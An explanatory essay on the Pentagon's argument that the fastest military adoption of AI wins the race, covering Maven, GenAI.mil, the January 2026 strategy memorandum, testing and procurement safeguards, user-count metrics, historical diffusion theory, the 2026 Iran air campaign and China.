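# Military adoption speed as the measure of winning the AI race, and the case against limits on military AI

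## Military AI and the bodies that buy, test and supply it

Military AI is software that armed forces use to find patterns in large amounts of data, make predictions or automate routine work. The US military uses it to forecast equipment failures, match personnel to jobs, sort intelligence and help staff officers plan operations. The president's budget request for fiscal year 2027 included $58.5 billion for AI-related defense investments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).

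Officials at the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War) often describe military AI as a race. They say the country that gets AI into its armed forces and intelligence services fastest wins, so the government should remove whatever slows that down. This speed argument runs through the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026. Officials have used it to argue against independent testing, procurement safeguards and the rules that AI developers set for their customers. The main reply is that an unreliable system weakens the force that uses it.

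Both sides talk about adoption, which means putting a technology into regular use in units and offices, not just inventing or buying it. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its contract for Maven, its main AI targeting system, to more than $1 billion, which was buying rather than adoption. The adoption was the later rise in the number of people using Maven, from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. A senior official gave those figures at a conference covered by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

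### What the systems do

Image recognition software learns from labeled pictures to find objects, such as vehicles, in new ones. The armed forces want it because their cameras collect far more than their analysts can watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. The Army told DefenseScoop (2024), a trade publication, that in targeting, analysts first receive the software's detections, operations staff then check them against the commander's objective, and a confirmed target can go to the Army's artillery software to generate a fire mission.

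Language models are more general. Developers train them on very large amounts of text and code, and the same model can then answer questions, summarize reports or write software. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. Pentagon staff can use several commercial models for office work through a platform called GenAI.mil. According to a War Department announcement of May 2026, more than 1.3 million personnel used the platform in five months and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

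User counts like these are weak evidence of how much work gets done. In September, an official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) that the platform offered no way to build agents or work inside an email inbox. The official could do in 20 minutes at home, with a paid commercial model, what took four hours on government systems. This account is hard to reconcile with the announcement, unless access differs a good deal between offices.

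Automated air defense is older, and much of it involves no machine learning. The US Army's ground-based Patriot missile defense system uses software that tracks objects by radar and classifies them by rules that engineers wrote. In automatic mode, the system fires its interceptors unless the crew steps in, because an incoming ballistic missile leaves little time for a slower response.

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Israel's Harpy drone, a long-standing example, circles over an area and dives into enemy radars when it detects their signals. In 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap drones within about two years. Bajak (2023) wrote in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that the program faced immense technological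 and personnel challenges.

A targeting aid can come close to being an autonomous weapon. A representative of Palantir, which builds Maven, gave the defense publisher Janes the example of its software sending a message straight to an aircraft's fire control computer, so the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. The pilot still decides, but mostly based on what the software shows on the screen.

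### Maven and its language model

Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to apply AI to drone video. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. The name now covers several activities, but "Maven" below means the Maven Smart System, a software platform. The US military uses it in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

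Its users work from a live map. In 2024, the map at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, including satellites and drones. Image recognition models scan the video and put a yellow box around each possible target. A user can pick one, compare the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result, all in the same program. CSIS quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, as saying that people previously moved detections by hand among eight or nine systems.

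None of that needed a language model, but Palantir added one through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, software that connects a model to a customer's existing data and tools. In November 2024 it announced that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude onto classified networks this way. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to have a model on those networks. The platform lets Maven users ask questions in ordinary language, analyze uploaded documents, or set up an assistant that draws on their organization's own information.

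Accounts differ on how closely this involved Claude in choosing targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as an add-on, a sophisticated interface that helps the other parts of Maven work together but does not recommend targets. The role looks larger in the CSIS account, where a former technology chief of the program says that language models can find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action. The two descriptions are compatible, because a model that never recommends a target can still influence which ones a person looks at.

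Palantir can replace the language model with another because it sits in its own layer. Vincent reported that by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved Maven off Claude, and Maven's users were working with OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). This is partly a sales claim, because Sankar also credited the ability to switch models with driving Palantir's commercial growth.

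### The offices and the companies

The Pentagon created the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in December 2021, and the office absorbed several smaller data and AI offices. It works to speed up the adoption of AI across the Pentagon. It also leads on assurance, which means producing evidence that a system does what it should, within known limits. For an image recognizer, this could mean testing the software on pictures that were not in its training data, including some taken in snow or dust, and recording how often it mistakes a bus for a missile launcher.

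An office with both jobs will sometimes have to choose between them, and the Pentagon has been slow to settle who is responsible for what. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by Congress's auditors, recommends that the Pentagon define these roles. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved CDAO under its research and engineering branch, whose head, Emil Michael, is also the department's chief technology officer. A year later officials told the auditors they were still coordinating the documents on these roles and expected to finish by April 2027.

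A different official, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, is responsible for independent testing. *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, 2023) describes the director as the defense secretary's senior adviser on operational testing. In operational testing, typical users try a system in realistic conditions to see whether it works in the field. The Pentagon calls an engineer's laboratory measurements of error rates developmental testing. An operational test of the same image recognizer would have an ordinary targeting team use it at night with a poor data link, and record what the team got right. The armed services' own test agencies run such trials. The director's office, which does not answer to the officials who buy the systems, sets the policy, oversees the larger programs and reports on the results. Pentagon leaders cut the office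 back in 2025.

The suppliers are mostly commercial companies. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make the models. Palantir, an integrator, builds other companies' models into a product that soldiers can use. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also rent out the computers the software runs on. In May 2026 the War Department announced that eight companies, not including Anthropic, had agreed to supply AI on classified networks: SpaceX (the owner of xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

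### From contract to fielding

A model reaches a military user through a contract, usage terms, security approval, testing and finally fielding. Someone can refuse at each step, and most of the later dispute is about who should keep the power to refuse.

The contract may be with the developer or with an integrator. Anthropic's model Claude came into Maven through Palantir, and in July 2025 the Pentagon also signed a contract with Anthropic itself, worth up to $200 million. Either party can decline to sign. Congress can also block a contract by withholding the money or passing a law.

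Most developers have a usage policy that sets out what customers may do with a model, and they enforce it by contract, by training the model to refuse certain requests, or both. Anthropic's terms, for example, ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had accepted those restrictions but asked Anthropic to drop them when the two sides renegotiated in 2026. It wanted an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, regardless of the developer's policy. It was asking the same of three other developers, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

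At this step, a private company can say no to the armed forces, and Anthropic did. On February 27, 2026, President Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to designate the company a supply chain risk, as Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports. Such a designation is a legal finding that excludes a supplier's product from Pentagon systems on security grounds.

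Software needs a security approval, called an authorization to operate, before it can run on a government network. A named "authorizing official" grants or withholds it. Approval for classified networks takes a lot of technical work, which Michael has given as a reason the Pentagon could not simply switch to other models when it fell out with Anthropic.

Maven's authorizing official, who holds this power, used to sit in the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery. A March 2026 memo from the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, moved the role to the research and engineering branch and put the rest of Maven's oversight in CDAO, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026). One branch of the Pentagon now runs Maven, promotes its adoption and approves its security. This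 may well be quicker, but it also means that no other agency can hold the system back on security grounds, at least at this step.

Testing officially comes next, but in practice it overlaps with the other stages. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for operational tests of AI. It requires, among other things, test data that shares nothing with the training data and that the developers never see. Testers must also evaluate the software together with the people who use it, since a model that scores well alone can still mislead its operator. Programs on the test director's oversight list need the director's approval for any exception. The director cannot veto fielding outright, but the officials in charge of the program must have the test results when they make that decision.

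The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, and explicitly excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature. It therefore covers Maven's image recognition but not its language model. Language models are not entirely exempt from testing, because the Department of Defense's general policy, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), applies to the systems the department acquires whether or not they contain AI. But the exclusion leaves testers without an agreed method for the kind of AI that the Pentagon is now spreading fastest.

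Fielding is when units get a system and start to rely on it. Under the formal process, a large system becomes a "program of record" with its own line in the budget, and the armed services then organize training and maintenance. Maven was fielded first, and already had tens of thousands of users when Feinberg ordered it made a program of record in March 2026. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that Maven would probably not have grown as it did under the formal process, which supports the speed argument. She also said that the delay in making it a program of record had left its users without formal training.

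After the military fields an AI system, people can still refuse individual strikes. In the targeting process Defense One describes, intelligence staff draw up possible targets and a "no strike" list of places such as schools, a specialist matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, and planners turn the result into orders. Pentagon policy still requires a human to select every target. The head of Central Command has said AI lets planners do hours or days of this work in seconds, which also leaves the lawyer and the commander less time to object.

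## Winning defined as the fastest military adoption

Proponents of the speed argument define the winner of the AI race as the country whose armed forces and intelligence services adopt AI soonest and most widely. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, summarized this definition as "Speed defines victory in the AI era," as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Other people define the winner as the country whose developers have the most capable models, or the one whose businesses and public services use AI the most.

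The same country can be ahead under one of these definitions and behind under another. In Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), the transcript of a June event, Michael says that the United States has the best researchers and models. But only 19.5% of American companies were using AI in May 2026, slightly down from before, according to a Census Bureau survey cited in Rogelberg's *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (2026). So a country can lead in models while most of its companies, or its army, barely use them, and the speed argument is about the army's use.

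### From a deadline to a race

An early version of this definition came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan body that reported in 2021. Its chair, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and its vice chair, former deputy defense secretary Robert Work, wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies must be "AI-ready" by 2025. The reason, according to NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary*, was that US forces could lose their technical advantage within a decade unless they adopted AI faster.

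The commission was concerned with more than speed. In *AI and Warfare*, NSCAI wrote that advantage would depend on a military's data, algorithms, networks and weapons, and on new ways of fighting built around them. A military was "AI-ready" if its service members had basic digital skills, and the infrastructure and software to use AI throughout training and operations. A force can meet that standard by its deadline whether or not a rival meets it first. The commission told senior leaders to accept more risk in pursuing new technology. But it also wanted international standards for developing, testing and using autonomous weapons, as HSToday reported.

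The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 included all three definitions. Its outline lists military adoption alongside adoption across the economy, research into controlling AI systems and making them robust, and better evaluations. Under the plan, the armed forces must "aggressively adopt AI" to stay preeminent while ensuring that its use is "secure and reliable" (DefenseScoop, 2025). The plan also recommended that the Pentagon continue its work on responsible AI with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*.

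### The memorandum of January 9, 2026

Six months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the military definition into orders in a six-page strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026). He cited the Action Plan and asked for security several times, but the public text does not require systems to be reliable.

Hegseth ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force and named seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration within six months. They include GenAI.mil; Swarm Forge, which pairs elite combat units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with and against AI; and Agent Network, which develops AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Every service, combatant command and defense agency had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own, which CDAO would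 rank by "speed and impact".

In the central passage, headed "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins", and told officials to treat "cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables". He did not define either term. Cycle time usually means how long it takes to get from a problem to a changed system in users' hands, and the memorandum asks for feedback within days and for updates faster than the enemy can adapt. An adoption rate is the share of possible users who use a system. It is possible to do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a 40-person drone unit that rewrites its software every week has a very short cycle time but almost no effect on the adoption rate, while a chatbot that a million people open and nobody improves has a large effect on the adoption rate but a very long cycle time.

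Hegseth then told leaders to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Among AI researchers, alignment means how well a system's behavior matches what people intend, so an imperfectly aligned planning agent might pursue the wrong goal or ignore an instruction. Elsewhere in the memorandum, though, Hegseth used "aligned" for policies that agree with each other, so he may only have meant that officials should not wait until every office agrees. That would make the sentence much milder, but the technical reading seems likelier in a document about AI models. On either reading, he compared the two risks without estimating them.

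The memorandum lists "blockers" for officials to eliminate, including policies on data sharing, authorizations to operate, test and evaluation, certification, contracting and hiring. Hegseth set up a board that can waive non-statutory requirements, meaning rules the Pentagon made itself. He told officials to get new models to users within 30 days of public release, to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, and to act "as if we were at war" when weighing "risk tradeoffs".

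He also tied funding to the measurements. CDAO was to develop metrics for how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, and the Pentagon would rely mainly on these metrics to decide which systems get more funding and which to drop. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI would face a budget review.

Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counts the Pentagon's new strategy as the third of its kind in four years, and notes that the Biden administration's 2023 version also stressed quick adoption of commercial frontier models. The new one, however, is far more specific about how to do this, does not mention ethical use, and treats testing as one of the obstacles. Dan Patt, who interviewed Michael at Hudson, told him that he had read the earlier strategies, and Michael replied that the previous administration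 had lacked an action plan.

### The argument in four premises

Officials rarely set the speed argument out in full, but the memorandum contains all of its parts:

1. Military AI is a race that will last for the foreseeable future.
2. The side that adopts AI faster gains the advantage.
3. Usage limits, procurement rules and testing are what slow adoption.
4. Delay is riskier than failure.

Therefore, the government should remove those limits, rules and tests.

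The second premise doesn't quite follow from the first, although Hegseth's "therefore speed wins" implies that it does. In a race with no end, an early lead matters only if it lasts or grows. The Hudson Institute supplied the missing step when it announced its June event, claiming that the side fielding innovations faster "can impose compounding costs on enemy forces". This is a claim about what happens in war, and someone could doubt it while agreeing that the race is real. In September, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, relied mostly on the first premise when he answered calls for a slowdown in AI development, saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

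A person can accept the first two premises and still reject the conclusion, as the 2021 commission did. It believed that the US was competing with China and that adopting AI too slowly was dangerous. But Schmidt and Work called the shortage of skilled people the "single greatest inhibitor" to buying, building and fielding AI for national security. If they were right, removing tests would do little to speed adoption, and the Pentagon should hire and train more people. Stanley has named another constraint that waivers would not remove. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, reports him saying that the Pentagon and industry lack enough computing capacity, and that this scares him.

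Michael's own account of why so few staff used generative AI before GenAI.mil gives the third premise more support, but only partly. He said that it had not been clear where to find the tools or what people could use them for, and that "the rules were unclear". Rules were therefore part of the problem, but unclear rules can be fixed by clarifying them, and Michael added that GenAI.mil has written policies and guardrails.

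The fourth premise is hard to assess because it covers such different systems. A chatbot that drafts a bad job description wastes someone's time, but software that misidentifies an aircraft can kill its crew. Someone could accept quick failure in the first case and insist on long testing in the second. Michael seems to hold a moderate version of the premise. When an audience member at Hudson asked how to escape "the bureaucracy of safety", he said he wanted to protect troops and make fewer mistakes. He called the choice a matter of risk tolerance, which depends partly on the adversary. The memorandum's sentence on alignment does not distinguish between systems.

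The argument also uses "adoption" in two senses, but its second and third premises must both hold for the same one. Suppose a targeting team gets a new image recognizer in March instead of September because the Pentagon skipped the testing, then spends until December learning which of its detections to ignore. If adoption happened in March, when the team received the tool, the third premise looks right because testing would have caused a delay, but the second looks weak because the team gained little for nine months. If adoption happened in December, when the team could rely on the tool, the second premise is plausible again, but it is doubtful that testing would have delayed adoption.

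Engineers who want the military to adapt faster sometimes treat evaluation as part of adaptation. One such engineer, Shawn Venditti of the defense company Lockheed Martin, told the Hudson audience about a program, begun about 12 years ago, to build radar defenses that adapt to unfamiliar threats. For roughly two years the team saw it as an algorithms program. Then they realized that the system also had to detect when the enemy had impaired it, and ways of evaluating its performance became central to the work. His example covers one kind of system, and evaluation by its developers is different from an independent operational test.

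### What a user count shows

If adoption decides the race, officials need to measure it, and they most often cite the number of people using GenAI.mil. At Hudson on June 12, Michael said that 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI in December 2025, and that 1.5 million were now using it "every day". Use certainly increased a lot, but both figures need correcting.

The date of the starting figure is uncertain. James Mazol, one of Michael's deputies, said at the conference Harper covered that there were roughly 80,000 users when the second Trump administration took office in January 2025, and that they had "homebrew" models from military laboratories. If Mazol is right, the growth took about 17 months rather than six. GovCIO Media reports that an official counted more than 800,000 unique users on January 9, 2026, so about half of the rise to 1.5 million came within a month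 or so of the tool's launch. A photograph in DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* shows a Pentagon poster from December 2025 announcing the tool, which employees were "highly encouraged" to use.

The claim of daily use is almost certainly wrong. Eleven days after Michael's talk, CDAO (2026) announced that over 1.6 million personnel "have used" the platform, a total that includes anyone who tried it even once. In September Mazol put the total at 1.7 million and estimated that about half a million of them used it nearly every day. The number of prompts also fits occasional use much better than daily use. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users by May, which is about 44 each, or roughly two a week since the launch.

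A running total like this can only rise, so it would not show whether people had stopped using the tool. The total did level off. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported nearly the same number at the start of July as Mazol gave in late September. Graham's figure of more than two million users in one week appeared only a day or so after Mazol's 1.7 million. The number of people who used the platform in one week cannot exceed the number who have ever used it, so the two officials were probably counting different things, perhaps visits in one case and people in the other.

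Adoption is measured loosely for a variable that is supposed to be decisive. Even the size of the workforce is unsettled. Michael put it at 3.5 million, which makes his 1.5 million users about 43% of staff. Fortune (2026) uses 3 million, which would make them half.

The count shows that the Pentagon can give a huge workforce access to a commercial AI product within weeks, and that many people will try it. Half a million near-daily users would be a real change in how the department's offices work. The count is also fair evidence for one part of the speed argument, that lack of access was holding people back.

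The number of GenAI.mil users is a much weaker measure of military strength. Michael told the Hudson audience that GenAI.mil was for "the average employee" and not for "the warfighters in Central Command", and that the department was in the "very early stages" of adopting AI. One of his examples was a report to Congress that would take five hours of staff time instead of 200. Rogelberg, citing Congress's auditors, says Congress required about 1,400 reports from the Pentagon in 2020. If AI saved 195 hours on each, the total would be 273,000 hours a year, or the work of about 130 full-time employees in a department of more than three million. The many other uses of AI could save far more time in total, but the number of users doesn't show whether they do.

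The count doesn't measure quality either. Rogelberg repeats an official's story of a short-staffed team that used GenAI.mil to write a report for Congress and judged its own work to be its best in five years. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* goes further and claims that adoption is "already accelerating operational tempo", but gives no figures for tempo before or after.

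A tally of AI use would also count an office as a success even if AI had slowed it down. Joe Kochan, who runs a consortium of more than 300 wireless technology organizations, told the Hudson audience that a government office had recently installed a language model to help it meet cybersecurity requirements. The model stripped the attachments from emails the office sent him, and the senders didn't notice.

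Hegseth's funding rule could make the figures even less informative. If managers know that the Pentagon will judge a system partly by how many people use it, they have a reason to get people to log in whether or not the system helps them. His memorandum also calls for measures of mission impact, which would be a useful check. For Maven, the Pentagon might compare targeting teams with and without the software in the same exercise, recording how long they took and how many targets they got wrong. GAO (2026) promises something similar for the congressional auditors' own use of AI, with measures of both outputs and outcomes before the agency updates its strategy in 2027. The number of staff using a tool would be an output, and fewer errors in their work would be an outcome.

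The GenAI.mil figures also cover only the United States, so they cannot show whether it is ahead of its rivals. At Hudson, Michael suggested that China's leaders might use AI in place of officers they did not trust, and said that this would be riskier than the American approach of using AI to support human judgment. A military that handed more decisions to AI would be ahead by a simple measure of adoption, but Michael counted this as a weakness, so he too cares about how a military uses AI as well as how quickly it adopts it.

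## Whether faster adoption produces military advantage

The second premise of the speed argument, that the side adopting AI faster gains the advantage, is partly a historical claim. Armies and navies adopted railways, radio and aircraft carriers at different speeds, and political scientists have studied who benefited. Two of them doubt, for different reasons, that being first is worth much on its own. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks which militaries can absorb a new way of fighting. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University asks how widely a country can spread a technology after its invention.

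### Money and organizational change

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), holds that who adopts a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much the organization has to change to use it. Nuclear weapons were very expensive but required little reorganization, so they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Suicide bombing required major organizational change, which is why, in his account, al-Qaeda adopted it and older, successful groups such as the Provisional IRA did not.

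According to the theory, being first is valuable only while others are slow to copy. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, says copying is slow when a technology is expensive, complex and purely military, like stealth aircraft, and fast when companies have their own reasons to develop it. AI has some features of both kinds of technology. Businesses drive most of the research, and trained models are software that spreads easily, but training the most advanced models takes a lot of expensive computing. In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expected AI's many civilian uses to limit first-mover advantages in most applications.

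Broad adoption is harder because the most valuable uses tend to disrupt the organization most. Horowitz thought Project Maven would be fairly easy to adopt, since software that sorts drone footage doesn't threaten anyone's status. Replacing a few expensive crewed aircraft with swarms of cheap drones would be much harder in an air force run by fighter pilots. A military could therefore report high adoption figures while adopting only the easy uses.

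Prussia is a good example of faster adoption producing military advantage. By the mid-19th century every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph, but the Prussian army was the first to reorganize around them, combining them to move large forces quickly. It mobilized fast in 1870 and beat France. The lead was hard to keep, because other armies then reorganized along the same lines and commercial railway building gave the whole continent dense networks.

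The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but later adopters made better use of it. Britain was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, and for years it saw the carrier's planes mainly as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships. They used the carrier as a mobile airfield that could strike by itself, which changed naval warfare.

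Adoption-capacity theory is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance, because it is hard to measure how flexible an organization is before it tries to change. Horowitz used a terrorist group's age to measure its flexibility. Critics in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF argued that size would be a better measure. A measure for an organization as large as the Pentagon would probably be at least as contentious.

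### Spreading a technology through a whole military

Ding's argument was originally about economies. *The Innovation Fallacy* (Ding, 2024) argues that which country introduces a major innovation matters less than which countries spread it. The United States did not make the world's most sophisticated machinery in the late 19th century, but it used machine tools in almost every branch of industry. By 1907 it had more than twice as much machine horsepower per manufacturing worker as Britain or Germany.

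*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) extended this to armed forces, using electricity as its test case. The paper calls electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning that it keeps improving, has many uses, and brings its full benefits only when other things change too. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the plant, about four decades after the first practical dynamos. Military electrification was also slow. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took some 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

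Ding and Dafoe mainly compare Russia and Britain. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but it had few electrical engineers and imported critical parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans had access to detailed Russian communications and marching orders, and captured 100,000 men. Britain, with a much stronger electrical industry, built an effective wireless network and broke German ciphers. To test whether Russia simply lagged in everything, they also looked at submarines, which don't depend on a broad industrial base in the same way. Russia came much closer to matching Britain there.

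Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that this one case can't establish a general rule. Applied to AI, their theory predicts that a military gains little from being first with a particular system and a lot from adopting AI broadly, which depends on how many engineers it can draw from the civilian economy. They also expected the effects to take a long time, perhaps until the 2050s if AI follows electricity's timetable. That date now looks too late for some uses, given that Maven went from a pilot project to more than 100,000 users in nine years. But most of those users are doing familiar jobs faster, which is closer to a factory replacing its steam engine with an electric motor than to reorganizing production around electricity.

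Horowitz and Ding disagree about whether the leading military will keep its advantage. Horowitz sees a good chance that AI will spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries, in which case fast adopters will soon lose their lead. Scharre (2026) reads the war with Iran this way, arguing that cheap drones and AI are eroding the technological dominance the US military has long relied on. Ding and Dafoe expect the gap to last, because buying a new technology, such as a dynamo, is much easier than putting it to use throughout an army. If they are right, a lasting lead comes mainly from training a large number of people, and putting each new model into service within 30 days contributes much less.

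Proponents of speed can reasonably reply to Horowitz that if every lead is short, a military must keep adapting faster than its opponent to gain new ones. This argument is stronger than the claim that the first adopter wins, and it fits Hegseth's emphasis on cycle time. But it holds only if each new version works better in the field, which someone has to check.

### Targeting speed in the Iran campaign

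The United States began its air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on February 28, 2026. It struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in 38 days. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says the campaign opened at more than double the tempo of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It also says Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritize the first day's targets, a larger role than Defense One described.

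The most cited evidence for AI's contribution comes from an unnamed National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official who spoke to the journalist Katrina Manson for her book on Maven. The official said that image recognition raised the number of targets the military could handle from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding a language model raised it to 5,000. GZERO Media (2026) says that Maven could "process" that many targets, while Kane and Chaudhry refer to "targeting" 5,000 in a single day. The figure makes most sense as a claim about capacity, because the military never struck targets at close to that rate during the campaign.

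The actual rate fell after the first day. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) for the first 13 days lists about 6,000 targets struck, and the sheet for the first 29 days lists more than 11,000. The rate was roughly 420 a day from day 2 to day 13, 310 a day from day 14 to day 29, and 220 a day over the last nine days. The campaign average was about 340 a day, or 7% of the claimed capacity.

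Something other than processing speed must have set the pace for most of the war, perhaps the supply of aircraft and munitions or the number of targets worth hitting. The 29-day sheet lists more than 11,000 combat flights, about one for every target, so the supply of aircraft is a plausible limit, although missiles fired from the ground will have hit some targets. Making one step five times faster does little to speed up the whole process if another step is limiting the pace.

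It is also unclear how much of the first day's total was due to AI. In the Tech Policy Press interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson said that it "doesn't have to be because of AI", though commanders had told her they were using a variety of AI tools. Planners can prepare an opening day's targets long in advance, in which case processing speed matters least. It should matter more later, when launchers move and new targets appear.

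A comparison from before the war is better evidence that Maven helps. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. The corps needed about 20 people, while the 2003 cell had more than 2,000. One reason for such a difference, according to Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, is that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. An exercise is easier than a war, but freeing that many trained people would be a military advantage even if the number of strikes stayed the same.

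### Whether the war was a fair test

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, is the best-known skeptical assessment of the campaign. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer now at the research organization GovAI, concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes, but that this "neither led to strategic success nor changed the nature of how America fights". He compares the campaign with Vietnam, where the number of sorties and bombs was a notoriously poor measure of success. The comparison is reasonable, but he mostly asserts that the campaign failed, and he does not say what would have counted as strategic success.

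Military leaders say they succeeded. In the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026), General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, says that US forces took 38 days to achieve three objectives, which were to destroy Iran's missile and drone capabilities, its navy, and its defense industry. An official account by Lopez (2026), *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready*, adds that Iran agreed to a ceasefire and to work toward opening the Strait of Hormuz. These judgments come from people who ran the war or who work for those who did. They are also mostly about a different question from Steckler's, since a country can lose its navy without accepting the political settlement its enemy wanted.

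The war's outcome is an unfair test of Maven, which had no part in deciding what the war was for. A fairer test would be whether it helped more strikes hit their intended targets, but nobody outside the program can tell because the Pentagon has not published Maven's accuracy in this campaign.

Steckler's point is a fairer test of the speed argument, whose proponents say that speed defines victory. In Iran the US had far more targeting speed than it could use, and people still disagree about whether it won. A slower campaign might have gone worse, so this doesn't refute the second premise, but the link from faster targeting to winning a war needs its own evidence. The campaign is also weak evidence about a contest between near-equals, since the US had an enormous advantage over Iran in aircraft and precision weapons even before it added AI.

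### China as the other runner

American officials who talk about an AI race usually have China in mind. China's 2017 national AI strategy called for building a "first mover advantage", but ambition is a poor guide to how quickly a military will adopt a technology. Horowitz noted in 2018 that the Chinese navy had worked on aircraft carrier operations for two decades and was only starting to become competent at them.

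Ding has argued for years that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. In 2024 he cited an index of access to information and communication technologies that ranked China 83rd in the world, 67 places behind the United States. He also counted 29 Chinese universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 in the United States. These are civilian measures, and they are already old for such a fast-moving field. They are relevant to the military question only if Ding and Dafoe are right that armed forces depend on the skills of the wider economy.

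The same theory favors China much more when it is applied to drones. Steckler writes that to mass-produce autonomous drones, the US would have to expand manufacturing hugely and replace Chinese components for which no alternatives yet exist. So China could be behind in spreading software through offices and headquarters but ahead in the industrial base for the weapons that use it. Whether China is "winning" would depend on which of the two was needed in a war.

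Chinese commanders also seem to take the weaknesses of other countries' AI seriously. Steckler cites reports that China is training soldiers for "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting flaws in its algorithms. This training would have little point if they expected American systems to be hard to fool. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) reports that China has joined the US, Britain and France in saying that it will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. The pledge is hard to verify, but it suggests that Beijing doesn't think faster adoption is better in every area.

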